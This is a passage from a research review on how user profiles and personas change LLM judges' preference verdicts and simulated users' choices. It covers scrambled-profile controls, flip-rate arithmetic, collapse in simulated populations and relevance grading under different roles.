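The lack of variety in candidate answers also affects training. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used requests from PRISM to try to train Llama models towards each end of the two dimensions. With ordinary candidate answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as expected by chance. With deliberately varied answers, they won around 70% to 90% of comparisons. A GPT-4o judge was told which value to favour, and it both chose the preferred answers and scored the results. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from the candidate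 answers, but adds no evidence about human preferences.

PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, were among the ordinary candidates that failed. Their similar values may help explain why Dong and colleagues found that adding profiles improved accuracy only slightly on PRISM.

*Community Alignment*, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, uses deliberately varied answers. Such answers are good for testing whether a model can use a profile at all, but they probably exaggerate how often the profile would matter among the answers that assistants normally write. Flip rates from deliberately varied pairs therefore shouldn't be compared directly with those from ordinary pairs.

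### Judge prompts with shared criteria

The judge's instructions can limit what the personas disagree about. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to train judges that predict how a population splits over two answers. To get labels, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare answers under seven personas, including a technical specialist, a safety advocate and a champion of concision.

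All seven prompts list helpfulness and accuracy as criteria, and six also list relevance. Six of the personas add their own emphasis, such as tone, originality or brevity. The seventh, an everyday user with no special emphasis, has four times the weight of each of the others, so about 40% of the verdicts should come from it.

In the formula, a prompt of this kind raises the weights on helpfulness and accuracy for every persona, so the personas differ mainly in one other weight. The persona that favors concision is still instructed to value accuracy and will probably reject a short answer that is wrong. If these personas rarely disagreed about correctness, the researchers' instructions would be an obvious reason. The design suits the purpose of Li and colleagues, but it can't show which verdicts a persona would change if the prompt didn't set its priorities.

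In one example, a user asks for help with a rash on the neck. One answer is a long list of remedies that breaks off at the end, and the other is a single sentence recommending an allergist. Gemini's ten verdicts split evenly. The champion of concision and the safety advocate may have preferred the short answer while others preferred the list. But the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so the same persona could also have voted differently on another run, and the even split alone doesn't show whether the personas or random sampling caused it.

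A prompt can avoid the problem by leaving the criteria out, as the one used by Dong and colleagues did.

### Giving the judge the wrong profile

A scrambled profile looks like a normal profile but no longer matches the user. If it changes the verdicts as much as the real one does, the effect doesn't come from information about that person. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applied this control in a benchmark of 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese AI assistant. Each profile gives seven facts about the user: age group, life stage, region, schooling, device type, how heavily they use the assistant and how they tend to rate its answers.

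Seven assistants answered every request twice, once with the user's profile and once without. A reward model trained on real users' behaviour then compared the two answers. When the reward model had no profile, it preferred the answer written without one in 62.5% of comparisons. Giving it the user's real profile lowered that share by 7.7 points, to 54.8%.

Scrambling the profile removed 57% of the 7.7-point shift, or about 4.4 points. The other 3.3 points or so remained even though the judge had the wrong profile. Hong and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from matching the profile to the user and not just from having profile text in the prompt. That holds for the part that scrambling removed. Without this control, they would have attributed the whole shift to the profile's information.

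The remaining 43% isn't necessarily noise. About two thirds of the users rarely or never rate answers, so a scrambled profile will often still contain something true about the user. Matching explained 66% of the effect for users who give a lot of feedback but only 34% for those who give none.

These results also cast doubt on the assumption behind *PERSONA*. Even with the real profile, the reward model chose the tailored answer only 45.2% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-4 in *PERSONA*. Length may be part of the reason. Six of the seven assistants tended to write shorter answers when they had the profile, and those that shortened their answers most did worst.

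Another part of the benchmark comes closer to testing the claim about surface preferences. It has 800 fixed pairs of answers, each marked with the answer the real user selected. The researchers sorted the pairs into four groups of 200 according to what made the selected answer better. Nineteen judges, including the trained reward model, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tried to predict the users' choices with and without the profile.

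| What made the selected answer better | Average change in accuracy with the profile | Judges that improved |
|---|---|---|
| It recognised the user's current state | −0.7 points | 6 of 19 |
| It inferred an underlying need | −1.9 points | 6 of 19 |
| It suited the user's preferred style | +10.7 points | 19 of 19 |
| It respected a long-term preference | +1.7 points | 10 of 19 |

Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 59% to 68% on the style pairs and stayed at 62% on the pairs about needs. The gain seems to come from the content of the profile. An empty profile changed the trained reward model's accuracy by only 0.1 points overall, while reversing all seven facts changed it by 7.3 points overall and by 17.4 points on the style pairs.

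This is good evidence, based on real users' choices, that profiles help most with style. But the judges had more room to improve on style, since without a profile the general-purpose models averaged only 53.6% on those pairs, barely better than guessing. The other three groups don't correspond neatly to correctness or contested values, and the researchers had screened out politically sensitive conversations.

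Small changes in accuracy are also hard to measure when many verdicts flip. With t and a again the shares of flips towards and away from the person's choice, the standard error of t − a over n pairs is

√[(t + a − (t − a)²) / n].

If a profile flipped 20% of a judge's verdicts, half in each direction, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points with 200 pairs and 3 points with 1,000. A two-point change for a single judge in one of these groups is therefore too small to distinguish from chance.

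### A profile that says almost nothing

A profile can change a model's choice even when it contains no useful information. In the revised version of *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked Gemma 4 12B to choose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. Without a profile, the model chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.915. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer" reduced this to 0.562, while a description of a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices raised it to almost 1.

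The empty sentence gives no tastes, income or age. Adding five blank lines after the question had nearly the same effect, lowering the probability to 0.593. So the drop may be unrelated to how the model imagines a consumer.

The choice of baseline can even change whether a profile seems to raise or lower a preference. If another profile produced a probability of 0.70, it would seem to weaken the model's preference for the cheaper flight when compared with no profile, but strengthen it when compared with the empty sentence.

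A researcher who recorded only the more likely choice would miss the drop from 0.915 to 0.562, because Flight A is more likely under both prompts. If the researcher instead sampled one verdict from each prompt, the two verdicts would disagree about 45% of the time, compared with 16% for two default runs. Comparison with a repeated default run would therefore reveal a change, but not whether the profile's meaning caused it. A researcher has to change the wording to detect its effect, because repeating an unchanged prompt samples from the same probabilities every time, as Mohammadi points out.

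Mohammadi also used the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to the choice. The method adds the parts one at a time, measures how much each changes the model's log-odds of answering A, and averages the results over different orders. The sentence about the consumer received only about 1% of the credit, but the share of the question's credit that went to prices and travel times rose from 21.2% to 33.5%. The sentence seems to have worked mainly by changing how the model responded to the flights, much as new weights would.

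This result comes from one question put to one fairly small model, so the size of the drop may be unusual. But even a smaller effect could produce the pattern that the claim about surface preferences predicts. In the earlier arithmetic example, the correct answer led by 1.6, while the warmer of two correct answers led by 0.2. An empty sentence that lowered both margins by 0.5 would reverse the second verdict but not the first. Gemma's margin fell by about 2.1 on the same scale. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of empty and scrambled profiles separately for each kind of question.

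### What a fair test needs

The answers should be finished before anyone looks at the profiles, and every simulated user should judge the same ones. For each request, researchers could write a matched pair of answers for each kind of question. If the request is about a proposed tram line, the style pair could have one brisk answer and one chatty one. In the taste pair, one answer could draw its examples from football and the other from cooking. In the correctness pair, one answer could misstate the published cost. In the contested pair, one answer could argue for the line and the other against it. The answers in each pair should otherwise be as similar as possible.

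The default judgments should also be about equally firm for all four kinds. Otherwise, the model may keep preferring a correct answer under a new profile only because its default preference for that answer was stronger. Obvious errors will rarely produce close judgments, so some of the correctness pairs need errors that the model finds hard to detect.

The model would judge each pair of answers with no profile, an empty one, the person's real profile and a scrambled one of the same length and format. The prompt should not list any criteria. Each comparison should be repeated with the answers in both orders, over several runs and with a few wordings of the same profile. If real profiles flip 30% of the style verdicts, scrambled ones flip 18% and repeated runs with no profile differ on 10%, the effect to report for the person's own information is 12 points (30 minus 18), not 30.

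The same subtraction works for accuracy, as long as the people the profiles describe have judged these pairs themselves. *Community Alignment* could supply some of the human data, since it has 2,582 requests where at least ten people judged the same answers. Researchers would still have to sort those answers by kind of question.

Some of the people should judge the same pairs twice, because human choices vary too. If people repeat their own verdict 80% of the time on style pairs and 95% of the time on correctness pairs, and all pairs of the same kind are equally uncertain, even a perfect simulation could match a single verdict only about 89% of the time on style and 97% on correctness. A model that scored 85% on both would then be much closer to the limit on style than on correctness.

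## Style, tone and topical taste

A profile can state a preference outright, for instance that the user likes short answers, so that the model only has to find the answer that fits the text. It can also list facts such as age and occupation, from which the model has to infer what the user prefers. Most of the large effects on style come from experiments with stated preferences. UXBench Pro, where profiles raised accuracy on style pairs by 10.7 points, is one of the few tests of inferred preferences against real users' choices.

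### Verdicts under a written style preference

In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) put short statements of a user's preferences into the prompt of a judge model, gpt-6-luna. On tone, the warm statement expressed a preference for friendly, relaxed answers with some humour, and the impersonal one for a professional tone without the AI's own opinions. On length, the concise statement expressed a preference for plain answers without padding, and the thorough one for depth, reasoning and a choice of options. The judge read either a single statement or a tone statement and a length statement together, then decided which of two answers suited the user better. It saw each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

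Shen and colleagues tested a training method by training four versions of the small model Qwen3-4B, one for each preference, and blending them for users who wanted two qualities at once. The matching blend beat the thorough version in 98% of comparisons for users who wanted warmth and brevity, and beat the concise version in 99% for users who wanted warmth and depth (ties count as half a win). These results also show that the judge responded to what the user wanted, because a judge with a fixed preference for short or long answers couldn't have produced both.

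Neither figure is a flip rate, because the answers changed along with the preference and the judge never gave a default verdict on the same pairs. The researchers also reworded each request to hint at the preference, for example by asking for a friendly and short reply, so the judge would have known something about the user's wishes even without the preference statement.

Three volunteers read the same statements and judged 96 of the comparisons, and their majority agreed with gpt-6-luna on about 76% of them. Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions, since the volunteers also had to consider whether an answer dealt properly with the request, while the model was asked only about the preference. This agreement concerns how a text is read. The requests came from PRISM participants, but the researchers assigned the preferences, so someone who likes long answers may have written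 a request that the study treats as coming from a user who likes short ones.

The statements also cover more than style. The impersonal one rules out taking sides, and the thorough one calls for more than one view. If only one of two answers about immigration argues for a position, a judge following the impersonal statement should reject that answer. A researcher could easily mistake this for a change of tone.

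### Simulated users who insist on a preference

A stated preference can also govern a whole conversation between a simulated user and an assistant. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve simulation studies for industry partners, two of which used such conversations. In one, the assistant controlled a home's thermostats, fans and blinds. The researchers wrote matched versions of 50 user profiles. In some versions the user put comfort first, and in others the user wanted the air conditioning to run for as short a time as possible. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each played all the users, and a program checked whether the outcome met that user's priority.

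Comfort-first users got what they wanted more often, by 37 to 45 percentage points when the assistant prepared the house for an arrival and by 53 to 81 points when it kept a bedroom comfortable. These gaps measure how well the assistant served the two groups, not changes in a verdict. Each group had its own criterion, so the assistant may favour comfort by default, or the test for short running times may be harder to pass.

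A similar simulation of a car assistant, with language models playing the users, varied whether users volunteered their travel preferences or waited for the assistant to ask. When the task was to cancel a stop, volunteering them raised satisfaction by 18 to 44 points, depending on the model and the preference. But when users who wanted to avoid tolls asked for a breakfast stop, volunteering raised satisfaction by 4 points with GPT-5.6-Sol and 14 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and lowered it by 36 with Claude Opus 5. So the effect of volunteering a preference can depend on which model plays the user.

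In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), the simulation's rules determine how much a preference matters. Llama-3.3-70B plays a user who wants help with a mathematics, logic or medical problem and has three stated preferences, such as wanting the key points at the end. The user updates a draft solution only when a reply is both helpful and in the preferred form, and otherwise repeats the preference. When an assistant running on the same model was given a memory of earlier sessions, these reminders fell from 2.98 to 1.96 per session, and the share of correct final solutions rose from 41.8% to 46.4%.

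In terms of the earlier formula, this rule lets a style violation override correctness. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that a real student can often learn from a correct explanation in an annoying format. The simulation therefore can't show how much users care about format. Llama also didn't reliably follow the prompt on coding tasks, so the researchers left those tasks out.

### Roles that change the answer

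Some evidence about personas concerns what a model writes when given a role, rather than how it judges answers. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), Ji, Lee and colleagues collected real requests in which a user had given the assistant a role, such as data scientist, and compared eight models' answers with and without the role. The persona describes the assistant rather than a user, and the models don't choose between answers.

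Adding the role raised expert-depth scores in seven of the eight models, by 1 to 20 percentage points. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the depth score barely changed (−0.2 points), and the score for complete, usable procedures fell by 4.7 points. A language model gave these scores, but judges from three other companies also found gains in depth and procedure overall. The gains remained after adjusting for length.

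Strict instruction following fell in every model, by 17 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 30 in Llama-3.3-70B. A program checked whether answers met requirements such as a fixed number of sentences, a ban on commas or an exact closing phrase. Longer answers didn't explain the decline. Most of it came from rules about the body of the answer, and compliance with rules about its outer form fell less.

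Ji and colleagues didn't test judging, but if personas have a similar effect on judges, a judge simulating a user might neglect other parts of its prompt, such as an instruction to disregard length. A researcher who adds a profile to a judge's prompt should check that the judge still follows the rest of it.

### Guessing which tone a person trusts

One simulation by Zhu and colleagues compares judgments of tone with and without profiles. It tested three opening messages that a music and wellbeing service could send to young users: one that cited science, one written in the voice of a warm companion and one that began with a question about how the user felt. GPT-5.6-Sol rated each message about 1,000 times on a seven-point scale of trust, with and without the profiles of young users. The study describes these users by age group and doesn't mention a preferred tone, so the model probably inferred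 their preferences.

The companion message scored 0.64 points below the scientific one without profiles and 0.09 points below it with them. The third message's lead over the scientific one grew from 0.04 to 0.25 points when profiles were added. The three messages ranked in the same order in both conditions, for trust and for users' willingness to begin, so a company looking for the most trusted message would have picked the same one either way.

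No real users rated the messages, so it isn't clear which set of ratings was more accurate. The study also had no scrambled or empty profiles, so part of the change may come from the mere presence of a profile, as it did when the prompt described Gemma 4 12B as a consumer.

### Choices between website designs

Persona prompts seem to change a model's taste easily when they specify what the persona likes, as in "you adore cheese". Choosing between two website layouts is a harder test because profiles rarely include anything about layouts.

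Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, obtained 29 tests that organisations had run on UXtweak, an online research platform. In 78 tasks, 2,073 people had chosen between designs such as app screens, illustrations or alternative wordings. The researchers showed the same material to GPT-4.1 and simulated the participants in two ways. The first used a single prompt that described the whole group, including how age, education and personality varied, and asked for 20 members' choices at a time. The second gave each participant a separate prompt with an individual profile. Where a test lacked basic facts about its participants, the researchers filled them in from general statistics, so some profiles don't describe the real person.

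To measure how widely the choices spread, they used normalised entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k,

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose design i and k is the number of designs. It is 0 if everybody picks the same design and 1 if every design is equally popular. The same researchers used the same measure in *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026), which covers 45 tasks in which 3,431 people indicated where they would click first on a page or diagram to reach a goal.

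| | People | One prompt for the group | One prompt per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design choices: average entropy | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Design choices: tasks that differed significantly from people | – | 44% | 91% |
| First clicks: average entropy | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| First clicks: tasks that differed significantly from people | – | 53% | 96% |

With two designs, the real people's entropy of 0.86 corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28. The group prompt's entropy of 0.93 corresponds to about 65 to 35, so it made people look slightly more divided than they were. The individual prompts' entropy of 0.28 corresponds to about 95 to 5, which made people look almost unanimous. When many simulated users choose the same option although their profiles differ, this is called collapse, and it also happens with simulated food choices.

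Collapse is bad for a survey, but the individual predictions could still be reasonable. Suppose everybody has a 70% chance of preferring design A and the profiles contain nothing that helps predict who will prefer it. A model that always answers A would be right about 70% of people, but its answers would make the population look unanimous. Assigning A to a random 70% of people would match the population's split but be right about only 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kuric and colleagues compared only the overall distributions, so we can't tell which method predicted individuals better. Still, if the profiles contained useful information about taste, the model should have chosen different designs for different people, and GPT-4.1 seldom did.

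The group prompt wasn't very accurate either. Its most popular design matched the people's favourite in 53% of tasks. With GPT-5.2 this rose to 65%, but the improvement was not significant. A typical task had so few designs that guessing might have found the favourite about 40% of the time.

Removing all the personal details from the group prompt made almost no difference, with simulated choices differing significantly from real ones in 46% of tasks instead of 44%. The researchers conclude that detailed personas bring no systematic benefit. Their result supports this for descriptions of a group but not for profiles of one person, because they didn't vary the amount of detail in the individual prompts. The group prompt probably did better than the individual prompts because the model had to generate many people's answers at once, which tends to make it vary them whether or not it captures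 how those people differ.

All three researchers also work for the research arm of UXtweak, a platform for tests with human participants that could benefit if simulated participants look inadequate. That is a reason to want a replication, although it is hard to attribute a difference as large as 44% versus 91% to a favorable interpretation of the data.

First clicks are weaker evidence about taste, since one button usually leads to the goal. The simulated individuals clicked on an average of 1.16 different elements per task, compared with 9.0 for the real participants. Kuric and colleagues speculate that the model treats these tasks as having a correct answer, which would make them resemble correctness questions. But that can't explain why the individual prompts also produced little variety on the follow-up questions, which mostly asked for ratings and feelings.

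### Preferences applied where they don't belong

One of the click tasks mentioned a family making plans, only to set the scene. This detail affected how some simulated participants judged the page, which they praised as family-friendly although it had nothing to do with families.

The same thing can happen with a user's preferences, where it is called over-application. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them fall asleep. An assistant that applies the remembered preference here will recommend fast tracks.

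In one test, a model reads a request and one preference, then decides whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions or let it determine the answer. When the right decision was to ignore the preference, people did so 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the models' prompt included a reminder to check whether the preference applied. When the preference should have determined the answer, GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time and GPT-5 82%. With several preferences in the prompt, all of them irrelevant, GPT-5 never dismissed the whole set, while people did so in 75% of cases.

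Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The evidence is weak, because the smallest of the four models had the lowest score. All four are also well behind current models. Since the researchers wrote each preference to go with a particular request, even the irrelevant ones may be harder to ignore than most of what an assistant remembers about its users.

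Their remedy is to consider why a user would have phrased the request in this way. If i is what the user wants, m the remembered preferences and q the request, then

P(i | m, q) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m).

The last term is the probability, based on the remembered preferences alone, that the user wants i. The other term on the right is the probability that a user who wants i would make this request. Suppose the remembered preferences give rhythmic music a probability of 0.8 and calm music 0.2. A user who wants rhythmic music might ask for help with sleep 2% of the time, and one who wants calm music 40% of the time. The products are 0.016 and 0.080, so a user who asks for help with sleep is five times as likely to want calm music as rhythmic music. A method based on this reasoning raised the models' accuracy by about 35%.

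Simulated users can make the same mistake when they judge answers. For example, a profile might say the user likes short replies when the request is for a long bedtime story. A model that applies the profile literally will pick a four-line story over a four-page one, and a researcher will count a flip on a style question, although the parent who made the request would probably want the longer story. The phone-case choices that shifted with a user's appetite for risk may be a related error, although in that case the preference concerned a different subject.

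Over-application could therefore be part of why profiles seem to change judgments of style and taste so easily. To detect it, researchers need to test pairs on which the stated preference shouldn't matter and count how many verdicts the profile still flips.

### Instruction or prediction

For stated preferences, almost all of the measured change looks like instruction following. In the strongest examples, the profile practically states the answer. Zhu and colleagues asked models to play professionals reviewing a patient's record for a clinical trial, and the profiles specified each profession's responsibilities and what it looks for in a review. Depending on the model, 97.5% to 100% of the simulated pharmacists put the patient's other medicines first. Cramér's V, which measures the association between profession and priority on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 for GPT-5.6-Sol with the profiles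 and 0.06 without them. This shows that the model used the profiles, but it could have produced the same result with almost no knowledge of pharmacists.

A model that follows an instruction can also predict a person's choice well, provided that people choose what they say they prefer. The four statements used by Shen and colleagues summarise what PRISM participants said they wanted from an assistant. But the researchers assigned the statements to requests regardless of who had written each request, so the study can't show whether a participant who asked for brevity would have picked the shorter answer.

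There is much less evidence that models can predict unstated tastes. The best evidence is the style gain in UXBench Pro, which comes from users of a single assistant. In the website tests, adding a detailed description of the group produced no measurable improvement, and individual profiles mostly led to the same design.

Different models also produce different guesses from the same facts. In another simulation by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna played the same 1,000 customers and chose from ten prices what each customer would pay for services such as having someone inspect a flat or a used car. The two models chose the same price only 27% of the time, though they were within one step of each other 72% of the time. If the customers had been real, at least one model would have been wrong about the exact price in the 73% of cases where the two chose different prices.

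None of these experiments can show how much of the effect comes from guessing a person's preferences from facts about them and how much comes from being told the preferences, because none gives one judge both kinds of profile for the same pairs and compares its verdicts with the person's own. Measuring this would require people who have written down their style preferences and have also chosen between answers. A model would judge each pair without a profile, then with facts about the person, and finally with the written preference added. If accuracy rose from 54% to 57% with the facts and then to 70% with the preference, guessing would account for 3 of the 16 points and being told for the other 13.

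## Correctness, relevance and helpfulness

In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) asked the same simulated population questions of taste and questions with one plainly right answer. The simulated people tended to agree when one answer was right, but they also agreed almost completely about food. If profiles changed only surface preferences, the simulated people would agree on questions with a right answer but differ on matters of taste such as food.

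### Scenarios with one sensible answer

Özkan built the profiles from the World Values Survey records of 2,414 people in Turkey. Each profile gives a person's demographics, their answers about values and a short first-person description. A model, mainly Qwen3.6-35B, read one profile at a time and chose one of several options in an imagined situation. Some of the 16 scenarios had one normatively correct option, others were trade-offs that depend on a person's values or budget, and the rest concerned taste or identity. Each scenario ran three times with 25 simulated people.

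The severity of a collapse is the share of the 25 who picked the most popular option. Severity was higher in scenarios with a correct answer (correlation 0.55). Having a correct answer would account for about 30% of the variation in severity (0.55² ≈ 0.30). The correlation is imprecise because there are so few scenarios. If each scenario counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

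Profiles also made less difference when one answer was correct. Özkan compared segments of the simulated population using the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of two segments that chose option i. The result is the share of one segment that would have to choose differently for the two to match. It was 0.11 when one answer was correct and 0.37 for trade-offs.

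Part of that gap may come from the level of agreement among people and from chance, rather than from how the model uses profiles. If 95% of people choose the same option, two segments of equal size can differ by at most 0.10, which happens when all the dissenters are in one segment. Small segments also differ by chance. Two random groups of 12 would differ by about 0.10 if 90% of people favoured one of two options, and by about 0.24 if four options had shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If the segments in this experiment were that small, chance could explain nearly all of the 0.11 and much of the 0.37.

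On taste and identity, 92% of the runs collapsed, and about 24 out of 25 simulated people chose the same food. If profiles mainly affected surface preferences, taste should have produced at least as much variety as the trade-offs, so these results count against a simple rule that profiles change only judgments about taste.

The 92% figure is less informative than it looks, because Özkan didn't compare the choices with those of real people. Özkan counted a run as collapsed if its most popular option had a share roughly 15 points or more above the top share in the model's own forecast of how the population would choose, which is also the basis of Özkan's remedy for collapse. When Özkan tested such forecasts against real survey answers, they were too spread out, with a standard deviation 1.26 to 1.37 times that of the actual respondents. A forecast that exaggerates variety makes runs more likely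 to count as collapsed, and between 76% and 100% of runs crossed the threshold in every type of scenario. The food result doesn't depend on the forecast. Nobody knows how real people would have chosen from the same options, though near unanimity about food would be surprising.

In a separate experiment, income shifted GLM-5.2's choices in a plausible direction, but the model still made its usual choice for most of the high-income profiles. It played 60 people booking a flight from Istanbul to Berlin, and 80% of them took the cheapest option. Of the 27 people with middle incomes, 7% chose the more comfortable option, compared with 32% of the 31 with high incomes. The only two people with low incomes both chose the cheapest.

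### Relevance grades in five roles

Grading search results means deciding how well a text serves a request, which is closer to the judgments used to train assistants than choosing a flight is. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* had six models grade documents for 140 search queries, first with a standard prompt and then in five roles. The roles were someone with the searcher's likely interests, an expert in the subject, someone with a deliberately unrelated background, an assessor who checks the evidence, and a professional search-quality rater. For a query about whether teachers should tell parents about state testing, the first three roles included a single parent campaigning for school reform, a sociology professor and a designer of nightclub interiors.

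These roles describe the judge's approach to the task, so the experiment doesn't simulate a particular user's preferences. It is still a good test of whether a new perspective changes a model's relevance judgments. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the random variation between runs, and the model graded the same short summaries in every role.

They measured agreement with the standard prompt using a weighted kappa,

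κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)².

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of documents with grade i under the standard prompt and grade j in the role, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The weights make large disagreements count more. On a scale from 0 to 3, a change of one grade adds 1 to the penalty, and a change between 0 and 3 adds 9.

Measured by weighted kappa, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini stayed close to their default grades. The roles mostly changed how strict the models were or how much evidence they required, and seldom changed a grade from relevant to irrelevant. However, weighted kappa gives little weight to small changes, so it can remain high even when a role moves many documents by one grade.

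Whether such changes matter depends on how the grades are used. If a strict assessor lowers every document's grade by one, the better of two documents still ranks higher, so a preference pair would not show the change. A role can reverse a choice only if it affects the two documents differently, so grades can change quite a lot while most pair verdicts stay the same.

GPT-4o departed from its default more than the other large models, especially on the longer, more open-ended queries when it played the evidence checker or the professional rater. The small models were far less stable. The researchers used each model's grades to rank the search systems that had retrieved the documents, then counted how many places each system moved when the model took on a persona. On the shorter queries, systems moved an average of 0.86 places with Qwen-2.5-72B and 5.19 with Llama-3.1-8B. One system moved 32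 places. A researcher who uses a small model to save money could easily mistake this instability for sensitivity to the persona.

The unrelated backgrounds serve much the same purpose as the scrambled profiles in UXBench Pro, since they add a persona irrelevant to the question. On the longer queries, unrelated professional backgrounds moved systems by an average of 2.66 places, compared with 1.55 for subject experts from the same source. A change in the grades therefore doesn't show that the model drew on relevant knowledge about the person.

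The comparison with human assessors supports the same conclusion. On the shorter queries, giving Qwen-2.5-72B an unrelated professional background improved its agreement with the assessors on 74% of queries, while giving it expertise in the subject did so on only 63%. Professional knowledge is unlikely to explain better grades on unrelated subjects. GPT-4o agreed less with the assessors in every role, and on the longer queries its roles improved agreement for only 13% to 26% of queries. These results don't measure fidelity to the roles, because the human grades came from ordinary assessors rather than people with the backgrounds described in the prompts.

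### Two experts and four models

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried to reproduce the disagreement between two real experts. The experts had labelled 825 remarks by tutors, using categories such as giving a hint or prompting a correction, and then discussed the remarks they had labelled differently until they agreed. The researchers wrote a persona for each expert based on that person's doctoral thesis. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same remarks with each persona and with no persona.

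Changing the persona affected the labels less than changing the model did. The kappa between sets of labels ranged from about 0.68 to 0.90 when a single model labelled the remarks under different conditions, but from about 0.48 to 0.64 when different models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, were given the same expert persona.

The personas also disagreed much less than the experts did. The experts first chose different labels for 336 remarks (41%). The two GPT-4o personas based on them differed on 110 (13%), and some of those differences may be noise between runs. Only 40.2% of one persona's labels and 41.3% of the other's matched the experts' eventual consensus.

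He and colleagues also staged debates between the simulated experts. They gave two copies of GPT-4o the labels that the real experts had originally chosen for the 336 disputed remarks and let them argue for up to ten rounds. The debates reached the experts' consensus on 47.6% of the remarks with personas and 52.1% without them, so the personas didn't help even when the disagreement came from real people.

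This is good evidence that the thesis-based personas did little, but a thesis contains almost no information about how its author would label tutoring, such as where they would draw the line between a hint and a prompt for a correction. The study also scored the labels only against the consensus, so it can't show whether GPT-4o matched the first expert better when it played the first expert. The experts were still developing their definitions, so some of their original disagreement probably came from unclear instructions, and no profile of a person could predict that part.

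Researchers who want varied labels would get more variety from several models than from several personas. But the differences between GPT-4o and Gemini come from how companies trained them, and there is no reason to expect those differences to resemble the ones between two tutoring experts.

### How far general quality predicts personal choice

Stable verdicts about helpfulness could still be accurate if people mostly want the same things. *Personalized RewardBench* provides some evidence of how much their wishes overlap. Its 2,830 questions come from different users and concern the arts, lifestyle or society. For each question, the source data list criteria that an answer should meet to satisfy that user. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them. If the users' wishes were unrelated to general quality, a judge that saw no profile or criteria should pick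 the right answer about half the time.

The better judges scored well above that. Gemini-3-Flash was right on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 67% to 74%, and GPT-5.1 on 65% to 71%. Many smaller reward models scored below 70%, so the 70–75% range that the researchers set out to explain describes only the stronger results.

One example fits the earlier explanation that users share many preferences. In it, a user has a problem at work, and one criterion is communication with the supervisor. The preferred answer suggests a structured conversation, while the other avoids the relationship and discusses technical matters. A judge doesn't need to know the user to see that talking to the supervisor would probably help.

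How the researchers built the pairs probably raised these scores too. They intended both answers to be equally good apart from the personal criteria, but human raters gave the rejected answers lower marks for general quality. On the questions about society, helpfulness averaged 4.97 out of 5 for the preferred answers and 4.30 for the rejected ones. The answers also differed in style. After training on similar pairs, a simple classifier picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time using only features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" and "of". The researchers take this as evidence that style can't explain the results, but it may explain part of them, since 65% is well above chance and the best judges reach only 76%.

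The benchmark also shows that models' judgments of helpfulness can change with information about the user. When Gemini-3-Flash received the user's criteria along with their history, its accuracy rose by about 24 points, from about 75% to 98.5%. Only 1.5% of verdicts were wrong afterwards, so at most that share could have changed from right to wrong. The added information must therefore have reversed between 24% and 27% of the default verdicts, almost all in the right direction.

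That is a large change on questions about which answer helps more, so helpfulness doesn't fit entirely among the judgments that profiles leave unchanged. The test was easy in the same way as the *PERSONA* dataset, because the same model wrote the answers to satisfy or avoid the criteria and then judged them by those criteria. But the judge had to consider what the answers covered, so the change wasn't merely a preference for longer or warmer text.

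Adding a user's raw profile to the prompts of general reward models lowered their accuracy. In this benchmark, a profile consists of up to ten of the user's earlier questions with the background they gave. When a separately trained model turned this history into a list of likely criteria, the judges recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than their default. The judges could apply a user's criteria but had trouble working them out from the user's earlier questions. Among smaller personalised reward models that were retrained, the profile helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B but often did harm with Llama-3.2-3B.

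### Personas and factual accuracy

On factual questions, researchers can check whether a persona changes the model's ability to find the right answer. In these experiments, the persona usually describes the model itself, and the model answers questions instead of choosing between two answers for a user. The results are still relevant to preference judgments because a judge that becomes worse at arithmetic will also become worse at spotting arithmetic mistakes.

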